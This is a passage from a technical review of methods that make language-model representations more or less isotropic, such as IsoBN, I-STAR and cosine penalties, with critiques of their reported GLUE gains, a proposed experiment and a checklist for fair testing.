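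Rescaling also leaves correlations unchanged, so the penalty on the correlation matrix would be the same before and after. If all the dimensions were equally correlated with one another, they would all get the same γ, and their relative sizes would change only through σ. This is a limitation for RoBERTa, whose dimensions tend to form one very large cluster, because the method can only reduce that cluster's influence relative to the dimensions outside it.

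The version in the experiments differs from the basic formula in four ways.

An exponent β sets the strength of the correction, so the factor becomes θ_i = (σ_i γ_i + ε)^(−β), with ε = 0.1 to prevent division by very small numbers. Setting β to 0 gives plain fine-tuning, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction. In the three-dimensional example, β = 0.5 would make the two directions equal (ignoring ε). But β also applies to σ_i, and only β = 1 fully equalises the standard deviations, so no single value is right for both.

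The method does not subtract the mean. Zhou, Lin and Ren found that the mean is very unstable during training, and it has no effect on the principal directions.

The factors are small and slowed the fall in training loss, so a common multiplier restores the original total variance. The published multiplier is the sum of σ_i² divided by the sum of σ_i²θ_i², but restoring the total requires the square root of that ratio. Without the square root, the total in the example rises from 3 to 6, and if a typical γ were 400, the vectors would become about 400 times longer. Implementations should therefore include the square root.

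*Moving averages.* As in the running-average version of the correlation penalty, the method stores σ and the covariances and updates them after each batch:

new σ = old σ + α(batch σ − old σ)

With the published value of α = 0.95, the newest batch gets 95 percent of the weight, so the average is barely more precise than an estimate from that batch alone. Zhou, Lin and Ren may have meant the opposite convention, in which the previous average gets 95 percent of the weight and the result is about as precise as an estimate from 39 batches.

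The choice has a large effect on γ, because chance correlations inflate it. With one batch of 32 sentences, an independent dimension has an expected γ of about 25.7 instead of 1, and a dimension with one duplicate has about 26.7 instead of 2. The method would hardly distinguish the two, although a cluster of 300 duplicates would still stand out. With 39 batches, the expected values are about 1.6 and 2.6.

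### Results on seven tasks

Zhou, Lin and Ren fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-large with and without the method. The table gives median scores on the development sets over five random seeds.

| Task | BERT, plain | BERT, IsoBN | Gain | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, IsoBN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.83 | 83.91 | 0.08 | 90.48 | 90.69 | 0.21 |
| QNLI | 90.82 | 91.04 | 0.22 | 94.70 | 94.91 | 0.21 |
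| SST-2 | 92.43 | 92.54 | 0.11 | 96.33 | 96.67 | 0.34 |
| RTE | 67.87 | 70.75 | 2.88 | 84.47 | 87.00 | 2.53 |
| MRPC | 85.29 | 87.50 | 2.21 | 90.68 | 91.42 | 0.74 |
| CoLA | 60.72 | 61.59 | 0.87 | 68.25 | 69.70 | 1.45 |
| STS-B | 88.64 | 89.19 | 0.55 | 92.24 | 92.51 | 0.27 |
| Average | 81.37 | 82.36 | 0.99 | 88.16 | 88.98 | 0.82 |

Every score rose. The average gain on the three large datasets (MNLI, QNLI and SST-2) was about 0.15 points for BERT and 0.25 for RoBERTa, compared with 1.6 and 1.3 on the four small ones. RTE and MRPC account for about three quarters of BERT's average gain. RTE's development set has only 277 examples, so a gain of 2.88 points there means eight more correct answers.

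Scores on small datasets also vary a lot between seeds. *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (2021) reports a standard deviation of 1.84 points across 25 seeds for BERT-large fine-tuned on RTE, with the best run 2.4 points above the average.

Zhou, Lin and Ren used the same development sets to choose the settings, decide when to stop training and report the scores, which favours the method with more settings to try. Both methods had three learning rates and two batch sizes, but IsoBN also had three values of β, for 18 combinations against 6. If all the combinations were equally good, picking the best of 18 instead of 6 would add about 0.4 points on RTE, given the reported variation between seeds. That is only a small part of IsoBN's gain there. It is more than the whole gain on any of the large datasets, but the variation between runs, and so this advantage, is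 much smaller on those.

The plain baselines may be a bigger problem. In the 2019 experiments by Zhou, Du and Ren, plain BERT-base had median scores of 71.5 on RTE and 88.1 on MRPC, both higher than IsoBN's scores in the table. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head*, got an average of 87.5 on RTE from plain RoBERTa-large, against 87.0 with IsoBN. The set-ups differ (Yang and colleagues used a two-layer head, for example), so IsoBN may still help, but these comparisons suggest that a better-tuned baseline would have reduced the gain.

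The evidence that isotropy caused the improvement is weak. Zhou, Lin and Ren measured the share of variance in the top three directions, averaged over the four small datasets. For BERT it was 0.86 without normalisation, 0.84 with batch normalisation and 0.74 with IsoBN. For RoBERTa it was 0.86, 0.71 and 0.44. But they computed these figures on pretrained vectors with β set to 1, so the figures show how the formula changes its input, not whether the fine-tuned vectors were more isotropic. In both models, the top direction's share of variance fell most on STS-B, which had the smallest gain of the four datasets. The accuracy results also don't include a run with batch normalisation, so the contribution of γ is unknown.

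The RTE results don't fit the explanation well either. In the pretrained vectors, Zhou found that the highest-variance dimensions on RTE tended to be the most useful for telling the classes apart. On MRPC, one dimension had by far the highest variance but was of little use. Shrinking high-variance dimensions should therefore help on MRPC and hurt on RTE, but RTE had the largest gain in both models.

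### In use, compared with a penalty

Both methods compute the correlation matrix of the batch but not its eigenvalues. For 32 sentences and 768 dimensions, this takes about 19 million multiplications, which is negligible next to running BERT.

IsoBN is easier to tune than a penalty. Its setting β has a natural range from 0 to 1, and Zhou, Lin and Ren tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The right weight for a correlation penalty depends on the batch size and the number of dimensions. Rudman and Eickhoff's isotropy penalty has two settings, and they searched 24 combinations of them. Long moving averages also work better for IsoBN than for a penalty, because IsoBN's scaling factors need only accurate statistics.

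A penalty applies only during training, while IsoBN still has to rescale every vector afterwards. Since the statistics are then frozen, each θ_i is a constant that can be multiplied into the head's weights, giving an ordinary classifier with no extra computation. Under the published update rule, however, the stored statistics come almost entirely from the last training batch, which may be a small leftover one. Ioffe and Szegedy compute the final statistics from many training batches once training is over, and the same precaution would work here.

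IsoBN and isotropy penalties differ most for someone who wants to reuse the encoder. With IsoBN, the gradient on a sentence vector still combines differences between the head's weight vectors, but each dimension is multiplied by its θ_i. With two classes, the gradients therefore still lie along a single line, now tilted towards dimensions with less variance and fewer duplicates. A penalty at least acts on directions outside that line. Nothing in IsoBN's loss rewards the encoder for keeping information that the task doesn't need, and Zhou, Lin and Ren did not probe the fine-tuned models for other tasks.

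If a randomly initialised head causes the problem, another option is to train the head first. Yang and colleagues trained it together with a small set of extra or selected parameters, kept the head, restored the pretrained encoder and then fine-tuned everything. RoBERTa-large's average score on nine tasks rose from 86.96 to as much as 87.86, about the same gain as IsoBN's. More than half of this increase came from a dataset with 57 validation examples. Training only the head first, with the encoder frozen, gave no gain (86.74).

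## Comparing isotropy penalties with plain fine-tuning

The correlation penalty and IsoBN both beat plain fine-tuning in experiments by the researchers who proposed them. Two broader comparisons did not support increasing isotropy. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of making a model more isotropic and found no consistent benefit from any of them. Rudman and Eickhoff built a penalty that can raise or lower isotropy, and lowering it worked better. Both comparisons differ from the positive experiments in so many ways that the results may not conflict.

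### Three methods on GLUE, translation and summarisation

Ding and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with three published methods.

*Cosine regularisation* is the penalty of Gao and colleagues, which adds the average cosine between word embeddings to the loss.

*Spectrum control* works on the singular values σ₁ to σ_d of the output matrix, which measure how far the matrix stretches in each direction. It adds

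λ × sum over k of (σ_k − c₁k^γ)²

to the loss, which pulls the singular values towards a curve that falls slowly, so that the first few no longer dominate. A second version uses an exponential curve.

*Flow calibration* trains an invertible network to turn Gaussian noise into the model's vectors, then applies the inverse network to those vectors to make them isotropic. Like full whitening, this transformation is reversible.

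They fine-tuned BERT-base, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on the nine GLUE tasks with standard settings, ran each experiment three times and scored the models on the development sets. Flow calibration was so slow that they tried it only on BERT. The table gives BERT's averages on seven of the tasks.

| Method | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA | RTE | QNLI | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.4 | 88.8 | 53.2 | 59.0 | 88.8 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
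| Cosine | 90.7 | 88.2 | 46.9 | 56.4 | 89.6 | 81.2 | 89.3 |
| Spectrum, polynomial | 90.9 | 81.2 | 0 | 49.6 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 87.2 |
| Spectrum, exponential | 91.2 | 81.2 | 0 | 50.9 | 86.4 | 62.4 | 89.2 |
| Flow | 91.1 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 86.2 | 80.7 | 89.4 |

Spectrum control sometimes stopped the model from learning. A score of 0 on CoLA means the model gave every sentence the same label. The F1 score of 81.2 on MRPC probably has the same cause, because all three models got exactly that score with both versions of spectrum control, with no variation between runs.

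Ding and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement over plain fine-tuning in two of 100 comparisons across all models and methods. With a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. One of the two is RoBERTa with exponential spectrum control on WNLI, a small task about what a pronoun refers to. It scored 56.34 in every run, the same score BERT got with both versions, so the apparent improvement probably comes from another model that always gives the same answer.

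The significance test was weak, though. With three runs on each side, a gain has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant. For BERT on RTE that is 4.1 points, so the test would have missed a gain as large as IsoBN's 2.9 points. But the methods usually didn't raise the average score either. Cosine regularisation scored above plain fine-tuning in 12 of 30 comparisons, and flow calibration did so in 1 of 10.

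The translation experiments used M-BART, a multilingual text generator. Cosine regularisation left the BLEU score almost unchanged from plain fine-tuning (26.07 against 26.15 from English to Romanian, 23.03 against 22.81 from German to English). Spectrum control lowered it by 3.2 points for English to Romanian and 6.5 for German to English. In summarisation with BART, the English-language relative of M-BART, cosine regularisation matched plain fine-tuning's score of 38.21 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, and spectrum control scored about 0.8 points lower. Flow calibration did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on reduced versions of all three datasets.

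Flow calibration took 4.2 times as long per epoch on GLUE, 10.5 times as long in translation and 5.5 times as long in summarisation. Spectrum control added between 31 and 63 percent to the training time in translation.

Ding and colleagues advise against isotropy calibration as a way to improve performance. They suggest that transformers don't need it because their vectors are already isotropic within small clusters, as Cai and colleagues reported in 2021.

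Their results are less informative about a penalty on sentence vectors. Cosine regularisation and spectrum control both act on the output matrix, which in a text generator is the table of word embeddings. Only flow calibration changes the vectors the model computes from the text. They also measured isotropy on the output matrix, where the partition score barely changed under cosine regularisation or flow calibration (0.91 or 0.92 on most GLUE tasks, with or without them), so these runs can't show what happens when isotropy rises.

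The reported negative relation between isotropy and performance depends on the results for spectrum control, which raised the partition score to 1.00 on many tasks. Because the partition score also rises when vectors get shorter, and spectrum control's target curve is not flat, a near-perfect score may mean that the penalty shrank the embeddings. Shrinking them could stop a model from learning regardless of their isotropy.

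### A penalty that works in both directions

Rudman and Eickhoff's penalty, I-STAR, acts on the token vectors of every layer at once:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (1 − stabilised IsoScore)

The penalty encourages isotropy when λ is positive and anisotropy when λ is negative. Since IsoScore is (P − 1)/(d − 1), it does this by raising or lowering P, the participation ratio of the whole collection of vectors.

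The stabilising step deals with small batches, in which IsoScore comes out too low. Before training, the method runs part of the training data through the model and computes a reference covariance matrix from 250,000 token vectors. It then mixes this matrix with the covariance of each batch, a technique known as shrinkage:

mixed covariance = (1 − ζ) × batch covariance + ζ × reference covariance

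The method recomputes the reference after every epoch because fine-tuning changes the vectors. One passage of the paper swaps the two weights, but the version above matches the algorithm and the ablation, in which ζ = 0 means no shrinkage.

The effect of ζ follows from the small-sample law for the participation ratio. The chance correlations in a batch of n vectors add 1/n to 1/P. Mixing multiplies them by (1 − ζ), and they enter the sum of squares squared, so

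1/measured P ≈ (1 − ζ)²/n + 1/true P

With shrinkage parameter ζ and an accurate reference, a batch of n vectors gives about as much precision as n/(1 − ζ)² vectors would without shrinkage. That is 1.6 times as many for ζ = 0.2 and 25 times as many for ζ = 0.8. For 700 vectors from an isotropic cloud in 768 dimensions, the measured IsoScore is 0.48 without shrinkage, 0.59 with ζ = 0.2 and 0.96 with ζ = 0.8.

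The gradient flows only through the batch covariance, so a larger ζ also weakens the penalty, and at ζ = 1 the penalty has no effect. When Rudman and Eickhoff removed shrinkage, accuracy on RTE fell, compared with the best ζ, by 6.2 percent for BERT, 3.9 percent for ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT that reuses one set of weights in every layer) and 0.8 percent for DistilBERT. For BERT, that loss is far larger than any gain from the penalty on RTE.

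Implementations of I-STAR can skip the eigenvalue calculation, because the short formula for P doesn't need one and has a simple gradient. Rudman and Eickhoff say the original IsoScore can't be differentiated because it takes the diagonal of a matrix, but that operation is linear and has a gradient. The useful part of their change to IsoScore is shrinkage.

### Slightly better scores with less isotropy

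"Stable Anisotropic Regularization" reports results for BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT fine-tuned on nine tasks. Seven are from GLUE, and the others are SST-5, a five-grade version of the film-review task, and SQuAD, which involves marking the answer to a question in a passage. For each model and task, the hyperparameter search covered 27 combinations of batch size, number of epochs and learning rate. For I-STAR, it also covered six values of λ (−5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5) and four of ζ. The scores are averages over five seeds.

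The best λ was negative for every model on every task. With that λ, I-STAR beat plain fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, tied in one and lost in five. The average gain was 0.35 points. In 10 of the 21 wins, the gain was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. A few gains reached about 1.2 points, and the largest loss was 1.15 points, on DistilBERT's QNLI score.

These results are strong evidence that raising isotropy did worse than lowering it, because about half of the 27 choices of λ would have been positive if λ made no difference. They are much weaker evidence that lowering isotropy beats leaving it alone. Rudman and Eickhoff had 24 extra combinations to choose from for I-STAR. If none of the combinations had any effect, and they picked the best by the same five-seed averages that they report, I-STAR would still beat plain fine-tuning by about 0.9 standard deviations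 on average, which is more than the actual median gain of 0.7.

The tuning grid also had no λ values between −1 and 1, where the best setting may lie. In 19 of the 27 cases the best λ was −1, the mildest negative value tested, and no small positive value was tested.

Positive and negative values of λ with the same magnitude also differ in strength. If IsoScore starts at 0.1, a λ of −1 can lower the loss by at most 0.1, a limit it nears as P approaches 1. A λ of 1 can lower the loss by up to 0.9, so it can keep changing the vectors throughout training.

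Rudman and Eickhoff explain the result partly with an earlier paper, which found that anisotropic noise in stochastic gradient descent helps training escape poor solutions. But this noise is in the weight updates, and it can be anisotropic whatever the shape of the representations. Their other argument is more relevant. They argue that classification needs clusters, which conflict with isotropy, though the conflict is severe only when there are few classes.

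### The same tasks gain from opposite changes

IsoBN is designed to make the input to the classification head more isotropic, while I-STAR with a negative λ makes the vectors less isotropic. The table compares their gains over plain fine-tuning on the six tasks they share.

| Task | Less isotropy: Rudman and Eickhoff, average of three models | More isotropy: *IsoBN*, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | +0.91 | +2.88 |
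| MRPC | +0.54 | +2.21 |
| CoLA | +0.30 | +0.87 |
| STS-B | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| SST-2 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| QNLI | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The four tasks with the least training data rank highest in both columns, in the same order. If the level of isotropy caused the gains, changes in opposite directions shouldn't help the same tasks. Both effects could be real, since the two methods act on different vectors, but a simpler explanation is that scores on small datasets vary a lot between runs, so any method with extra settings to tune gains most there. Mild regularisation of any kind might also help most on small datasets.

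Weak baselines add to the doubt. Plain BERT averaged 59.0 on RTE in Ding and colleagues' experiments and 62.2 in Rudman and Eickhoff's, while its median was 67.9 in the IsoBN experiments. Zhou, Du and Ren had reported an average of 71.1 in 2019. The lowest and highest baselines differ by 12 points, about four times IsoBN's gain.

### Why the cosine penalty only moves the mean

Rudman and Eickhoff also tested the cosine penalty, this time on the token vectors of the last layer:

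loss = cross-entropy + (λ/M²) × sum of cos(x_i, x_j) over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here M is the number of token vectors in the batch and λ is 1. As with the mean cosine, the sum depends only on u, the average of the normalised vectors, and the penalty is

λ(‖u‖² − 1/M)

Once u is zero, the penalty has no gradient, however lopsided the cloud is.

A model can bring u close to zero most easily by shifting all the token vectors together so that they centre on the origin. Layer normalisation adds the same learned bias to every token vector, so changing that bias is enough. For example, shifting the four points (100±10, ±1) to centre on the origin lowers their mean cosine similarity from almost 1 to −0.33, but 99 percent of their variance still lies along one direction.

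The trained models fit this account. The cosine penalty changed the average activation mostly in a single dimension, and the last-layer vectors still had a participation ratio of only about 4 to 6. Meyer and Buys found the same in much larger models. Across nine models, their cosine penalty lowered the last layer's mean cosine similarity by 0.18 to 0.69, but IsoScore stayed the same or fell slightly.

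The penalty beat plain fine-tuning in only 7 of Rudman and Eickhoff's 27 comparisons. Its worst result was with ALBERT on RTE, where accuracy fell from 71.3 to 66.0. ALBERT also lost 5.0 points on CoLA, a grammaticality task. A cosine penalty lowered CoLA scores by 0.9 to 6.2 points in all three of Ding and colleagues' models and all three of Rudman and Eickhoff's, even though the two studies applied it to different vectors.

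Moving the mean should not hurt a classifier, because the head's bias can compensate for the shift. The damage probably occurs during training, because a strong penalty changes the encoder while it is learning a task from a few thousand examples. Rudman and Eickhoff also used only one value of λ here, so a weaker cosine penalty might have done no harm.

### Where the experiments differ

The table compares the two negative studies with the positive ones and the most recent test of both penalties. Meyer and Buys tested the models they had trained further on ten African languages with question answering, inference and mathematics tasks.

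| Study | Vectors changed | Test | Training data | Isotropy measure | Direction tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* | Last-layer [CLS] | Frozen model, new classes | About 13,500 messages, then 2 or 10 per new class | Partition score | More | Gains of up to 4.8 points with BERT |
| *IsoBN* | [CLS], just before the head | Training task | Seven GLUE tasks, small and large | Share of the top three directions | More | About 1 point |
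| Ding and colleagues | Output matrix; contextual vectors for flow | Training task | GLUE, translation, summarisation | Partition score | More | No consistent gain, some collapse |
| Rudman and Eickhoff | All tokens, all layers | Training task | Nine tasks, small and large | IsoScore with shrinkage | Both | Less isotropy slightly ahead of plain, more isotropy usually behind |
| Meyer and Buys | Last-layer tokens | Other tasks in the same language | 6 to 152 million words | Mean cosine and IsoScore | Both | Changes of 0.4 points or less |

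The results most likely disagree because the models were tested differently. A model tested on its own training task needs only the directions that separate its training classes, and cross-entropy already spreads representations along those. The intent experiments tested frozen models on classes they had never seen, where other directions could matter. The retest in Zhang's thesis supports this explanation, because the isotropy penalties' advantage over plain intent training shrank to at most 1.2 points after further fine-tuning on the target classes.

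*The number of classes* changed along with the test. The intent model learned 90 classes, whereas GLUE tasks have two or three classes or a similarity rating, and SST-5 has five. Clustering conflicts most with isotropy when there are so few classes, so a positive λ was at its greatest disadvantage in Rudman and Eickhoff's experiments.

I-STAR's penalty covers every layer, but it mainly changed the early ones. Even with a positive λ, the later layers stayed highly anisotropic. The runs meant to show the harm of isotropy therefore disturbed the early layers and had much less effect on the vectors that the classification head uses. When Rudman and Eickhoff penalised one layer at a time on CoLA, penalising certain layers of BERT and ALBERT worked better than penalising all of them, but there was no consistent pattern.

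Rudman and Eickhoff argue that the problem is mostly one of measurement, because earlier researchers relied on flawed measures such as mean cosine. This is right about the cosine penalty, which hardly affects isotropy. It doesn't explain the intent results, because the correlation penalty acts directly on correlations between dimensions and it improved accuracy, which doesn't depend on how isotropy is measured.

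The effect of the amount of data is harder to judge. The gains on intent classification were larger with two labelled messages per class than with ten on some datasets, and smaller on others. On GLUE, the gains from both IsoBN and a negative λ were largest on small datasets.

Meyer and Buys' results suggest that a positive λ is not always harmful. They tried both signs, found no benefit from a negative λ, and settled on λ = 1 for both penalties. I-STAR raised IsoScore in all nine models, and the average score across tasks changed by −0.2 to +0.1 points compared with ordinary continued pretraining. The cosine penalty changed it by −0.2 to +0.4 points. However, the evidence for these settings is weak, because Meyer and Buys chose them on the inference task, where their two tuning models scored only two or three points above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

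### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A single experiment on BERT-base could separate most of these explanations. The model would be fine-tuned on two tasks, the 90 intents and the two-class film reviews. For each task, the same penalty would apply either to the last layer's sentence vectors or to all tokens in all layers, with three strengths of λ in each direction and a plain run for comparison. With five seeds, that makes 130 fine-tuning runs, which is feasible for a model of this size. Each fine-tuned model would then be tested on new examples of its own task and, using linear probes on its frozen vectors, on other tasks.

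If reuse explains the disagreement, a positive λ will improve the probe results but not the model's performance on its own task. If the choice of layers explains it, a positive λ will do well when applied to the last layer and badly when applied to all layers, whichever test is used. If the number of classes explains it, a positive λ will help the intent model and hurt the film-review model. If most of the published gains come from extra tuning, the best positive and negative λ will beat plain fine-tuning about equally often on the tuning data, and both gains will mostly vanish on data not used for tuning.

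### A checklist for a fair test

1. Give plain fine-tuning the same number of tuning runs as the penalty. If the penalty adds 24 combinations of settings, plain fine-tuning should get 24 more combinations of its own, for example of weight decay and dropout.

2. Compare the baseline with published scores for the same model and task. If plain BERT reaches only 59 on RTE, fix that before adding a penalty.

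3. Try λ with both signs, include zero, and fill in the small values on either side. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.

4. Choose the settings on one set of data and report results on another. GLUE's development sets are often used for both, so set aside part of the training set for tuning and leave the development set until the end. Development sets can also be tiny. WNLI's has 71 examples, so one answer is worth 1.4 points.

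5. Run enough seeds for the effect you hope to see. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of Δ when runs vary with standard deviation s, each method needs about 16(s/Δ)² runs. For a one-point gain, that is 4 runs if s is 0.5 but 54 if s is 1.84, the figure that *Noise Stability Regularization* reports for BERT-large on RTE. Report collapsed runs as well, because a penalty may work mainly by preventing them.

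6. Include a transfer task and run the probe test on it, with the pretrained model's score for reference. Train the probes on a few labelled examples per class and again on several thousand.

7. Use at least one training task with many classes and one with two.

8. Check that the penalty changed P on held-out sentences, both in the layer it acts on and in the layer the classifier reads.

9. Keep the batch size and weight decay the same when comparing geometry. In 108 small models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found that larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix without reliably improving performance, and that lower weight decay reduced it. A difference in spread between two runs with different settings may have nothing to do with the penalty.

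10. Add a control that has no geometric aim, such as a little noise on the inputs, with the same tuning budget. If it gains as much as the isotropy penalty, isotropy is not what helped.

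## Deciding whether the remedy applies to larger models and to search

Most experiments so far used models of BERT's size, with about a hundred million parameters. Current generative models have billions, and fine-tuning usually trains them to write text rather than choose a label. Search models rank texts by similarity. In the closest direct test on generative models, an isotropy penalty changed scores very little. The remedy has worked better for ranking, but the gains shrink as a model's training for similarity improves.

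### How lopsided recent models are

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports that the input embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, are about 60 times more anisotropic than those of the next most anisotropic of the six models compared. Shravan measured the length of the average embedding in each model and the mean cosine between pairs of embeddings. The figure does not cover the hidden vectors that the layers compute.

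| Model | Mean cosine | Length of the average embedding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The factor of 60 compares GPT-OSS with Llama and leaves out SmolLM2, which would reduce it to 10. The average embedding is also longer when the individual embeddings are longer. If all the embeddings in a model were about equally long, a mean cosine of 0.05 would imply a typical length of about 98 in GPT-OSS and about 1 in Llama. The figure therefore mostly reflects long embeddings. GPT-OSS ranks only fourth of the six models by mean cosine.

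In recent models, nearly all the variance in hidden vectors can lie along very few directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* found that two directions held 98 percent of the variance in at least one layer of every Qwen3 and SmolLM3 model tested. The older OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 directions to reach 98 percent in the layer reported.

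This did not stop the models from transferring well. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on English versions of five tasks and tested it on other languages. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.67 and SmolLM3-3B 0.65, while OPT-6.7B averaged 0.41. OPT saw mostly English in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that anisotropy helps, but two dominant directions evidently don't prevent good transfer. The other directions also still hold information, since a probe on them identified a token's language 96 to 99 percent of the time in the layers with this geometry.

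### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers (instruction tuning). Many then use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. Preference training is a related method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

The argument that classification narrows the vectors is much weaker for generative models. With K classes, the loss pushes the final vector along at most K − 1 directions. A generative model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so this limit has no effect on vectors with 4,096 dimensions. But if every answer in the training set is "yes" or "no", the model soon gives nearly all its probability to those two tokens, and the gradient on the vector that predicts the answer lies close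 to a single line. Whether fine-tuning narrows the vectors therefore depends more on the variety of the answers than on the size of the model.

In *A Systematic Comparison*, instruction tuning sharply changed the geometry of a small model, BLOOM-560M, but had only modest effects on BLOOM-7.1B and Qwen3-8B. In BLOOM-560M, the number of directions needed to explain 98 percent of the variance fell from 20 to 2, and the representations of different languages became more mixed.

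If representations narrow after such training, that does not necessarily mean information has been lost. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial sequences produced by a hidden state, so they knew what information a good predictor should hold. They then trained the networks further with a reward that depended on only part of that state. For the other part, they measured whether a linear probe could recover it, whether the network's decisions still depended on it, and how much variance it occupied.

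The information's share of the variance fell by up to a factor of a thousand. Yet the part that helps predict the next token kept more than 90 percent of its original probe score in every transformer trained without weight decay. The part with no bearing on the next token kept between 57 and 100 percent. This second part nearly vanished only under very strong weight decay over 50,000 steps, and only with some training objectives. Li and colleagues report that such information also stays readable in open language models while their late layers narrow. Still, a new linear readout may need more training steps to find the information after compression.

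Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, left the next-token part almost fully readable (98 percent), but the network's decisions kept only 15 percent of their original sensitivity to information that did not affect the reward. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions reached the same reward and kept all of that sensitivity. An isotropy penalty acts on variance, so it does not directly prevent this loss. For a generative model that should keep its general behaviour, a penalty on changes in its predictions is more suitable.

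Outlier dimensions call for some caution because a model may depend on them. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, identified the roughly 5 percent of dimensions in Qwen2.5-1.5B whose average values were furthest from zero. Removing them raised the model's perplexity from 10 to more than a million, while removing the same number of random dimensions raised it to 35. Supervised fine-tuning changed which dimensions belonged to this group more than reinforcement learning did. Because the group is defined by averages, these results concern the vectors' shared mean more than their spread.

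Jha and colleagues also trained a single multiplier for each dimension after each layer and froze everything else. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 70.0 to 79.5, compared with 77.2 for reinforcement learning on the whole model. Multipliers change the variance of each dimension but not the correlations between dimensions at that point in the network, so the model could improve a great deal without any decorrelation there.

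Measuring the weights is no substitute for measuring hidden vectors. *GRRR* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) explains why this is uninformative. Training Qwen3-0.6B into an assistant changed the effective rank of its weights by 0.13 percent. A random update of the same size changed it by only 0.5 percent, but cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent.

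### Low-rank adapters

LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has only r columns and r is often 8 or 16. None of the studies above measured how LoRA changes the spread of hidden vectors. Jha and colleagues used LoRA variants only as accuracy baselines.

The algebra gives a partial answer. For an input x, the adapter changes the matrix's output by BAx, which lies in the span of B's r columns, so the output's variance in any direction perpendicular to that span is unchanged.

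The participation ratio can still collapse. Suppose an isotropic cloud has variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and a rank-8 adapter raises the variance of eight directions to 1,000. The ratio falls from 4,096 to about 18, although the other 4,088 directions are unchanged. The limit also applies only to the output of one matrix. With adapters in dozens of layers and nonlinear steps between them, the final vectors can change in any direction, even though each weight update is low-rank.

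LoRA removes one reason for a penalty. If the adapter is stored separately, switching it off restores the pretrained vectors exactly, and another task can have its own adapter. Information lost in fine-tuning then matters only if the adapted model itself has to handle other tasks.

### Penalties on models of up to 12 billion parameters

The closest direct test is the 2026 study by Meyer and Buys. They first measured nine open models on the same sentences in 30 languages. In the last layer of every model, languages with less text on the web tended to have a higher mean cosine and a lower IsoScore. The rank correlation between mean cosine and the amount of web text ranged from −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B to −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern was less consistent in the middle layers, and Amharic, the only one of the languages with its own script, did not fit the pattern.

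Scarce data could cause both the crowded vectors and the poor performance, so the correlation alone doesn't justify a remedy. The second experiment, which is more informative, continued the pretraining of each model on each of ten African languages with no penalty, with the cosine penalty, or with I-STAR set to increase isotropy. Both penalties acted on the last layer's token vectors. The table gives average scores on inference, knowledge and mathematics questions in those languages.

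| Model | Before | No penalty | Cosine penalty | I-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 21.9 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
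| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 |

Across the nine models, the cosine penalty raised scores by an average of 0.06 points compared with training without a penalty, while I-STAR lowered them by 0.02. Meyer and Buys emphasise that the cosine penalty helped four of the five models with at least 4 billion parameters, and that some of its largest gains came on the hardest task, mathematics. Without worked examples, Gemma 3 12B's mathematics score rose from 15.6 to 16.5, which is about two more correct answers out of the 250 questions in each language. With examples, its score stayed at 28.2.

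The size of the change in geometry did not predict the gain in score. The cosine penalty lowered the last layer's mean cosine most in the three Qwen models, by 0.49 to 0.69, but their scores changed by only −0.1 to +0.1 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, I-STAR raised IsoScore by 0.027, which in 4,096 dimensions adds about 110 to the participation ratio, but the model scored 0.2 points lower than without the penalty. This is fairly strong evidence that a narrow last layer was not limiting these models' scores. It is only weak evidence about middle layers, because the penalties hardly changed them.

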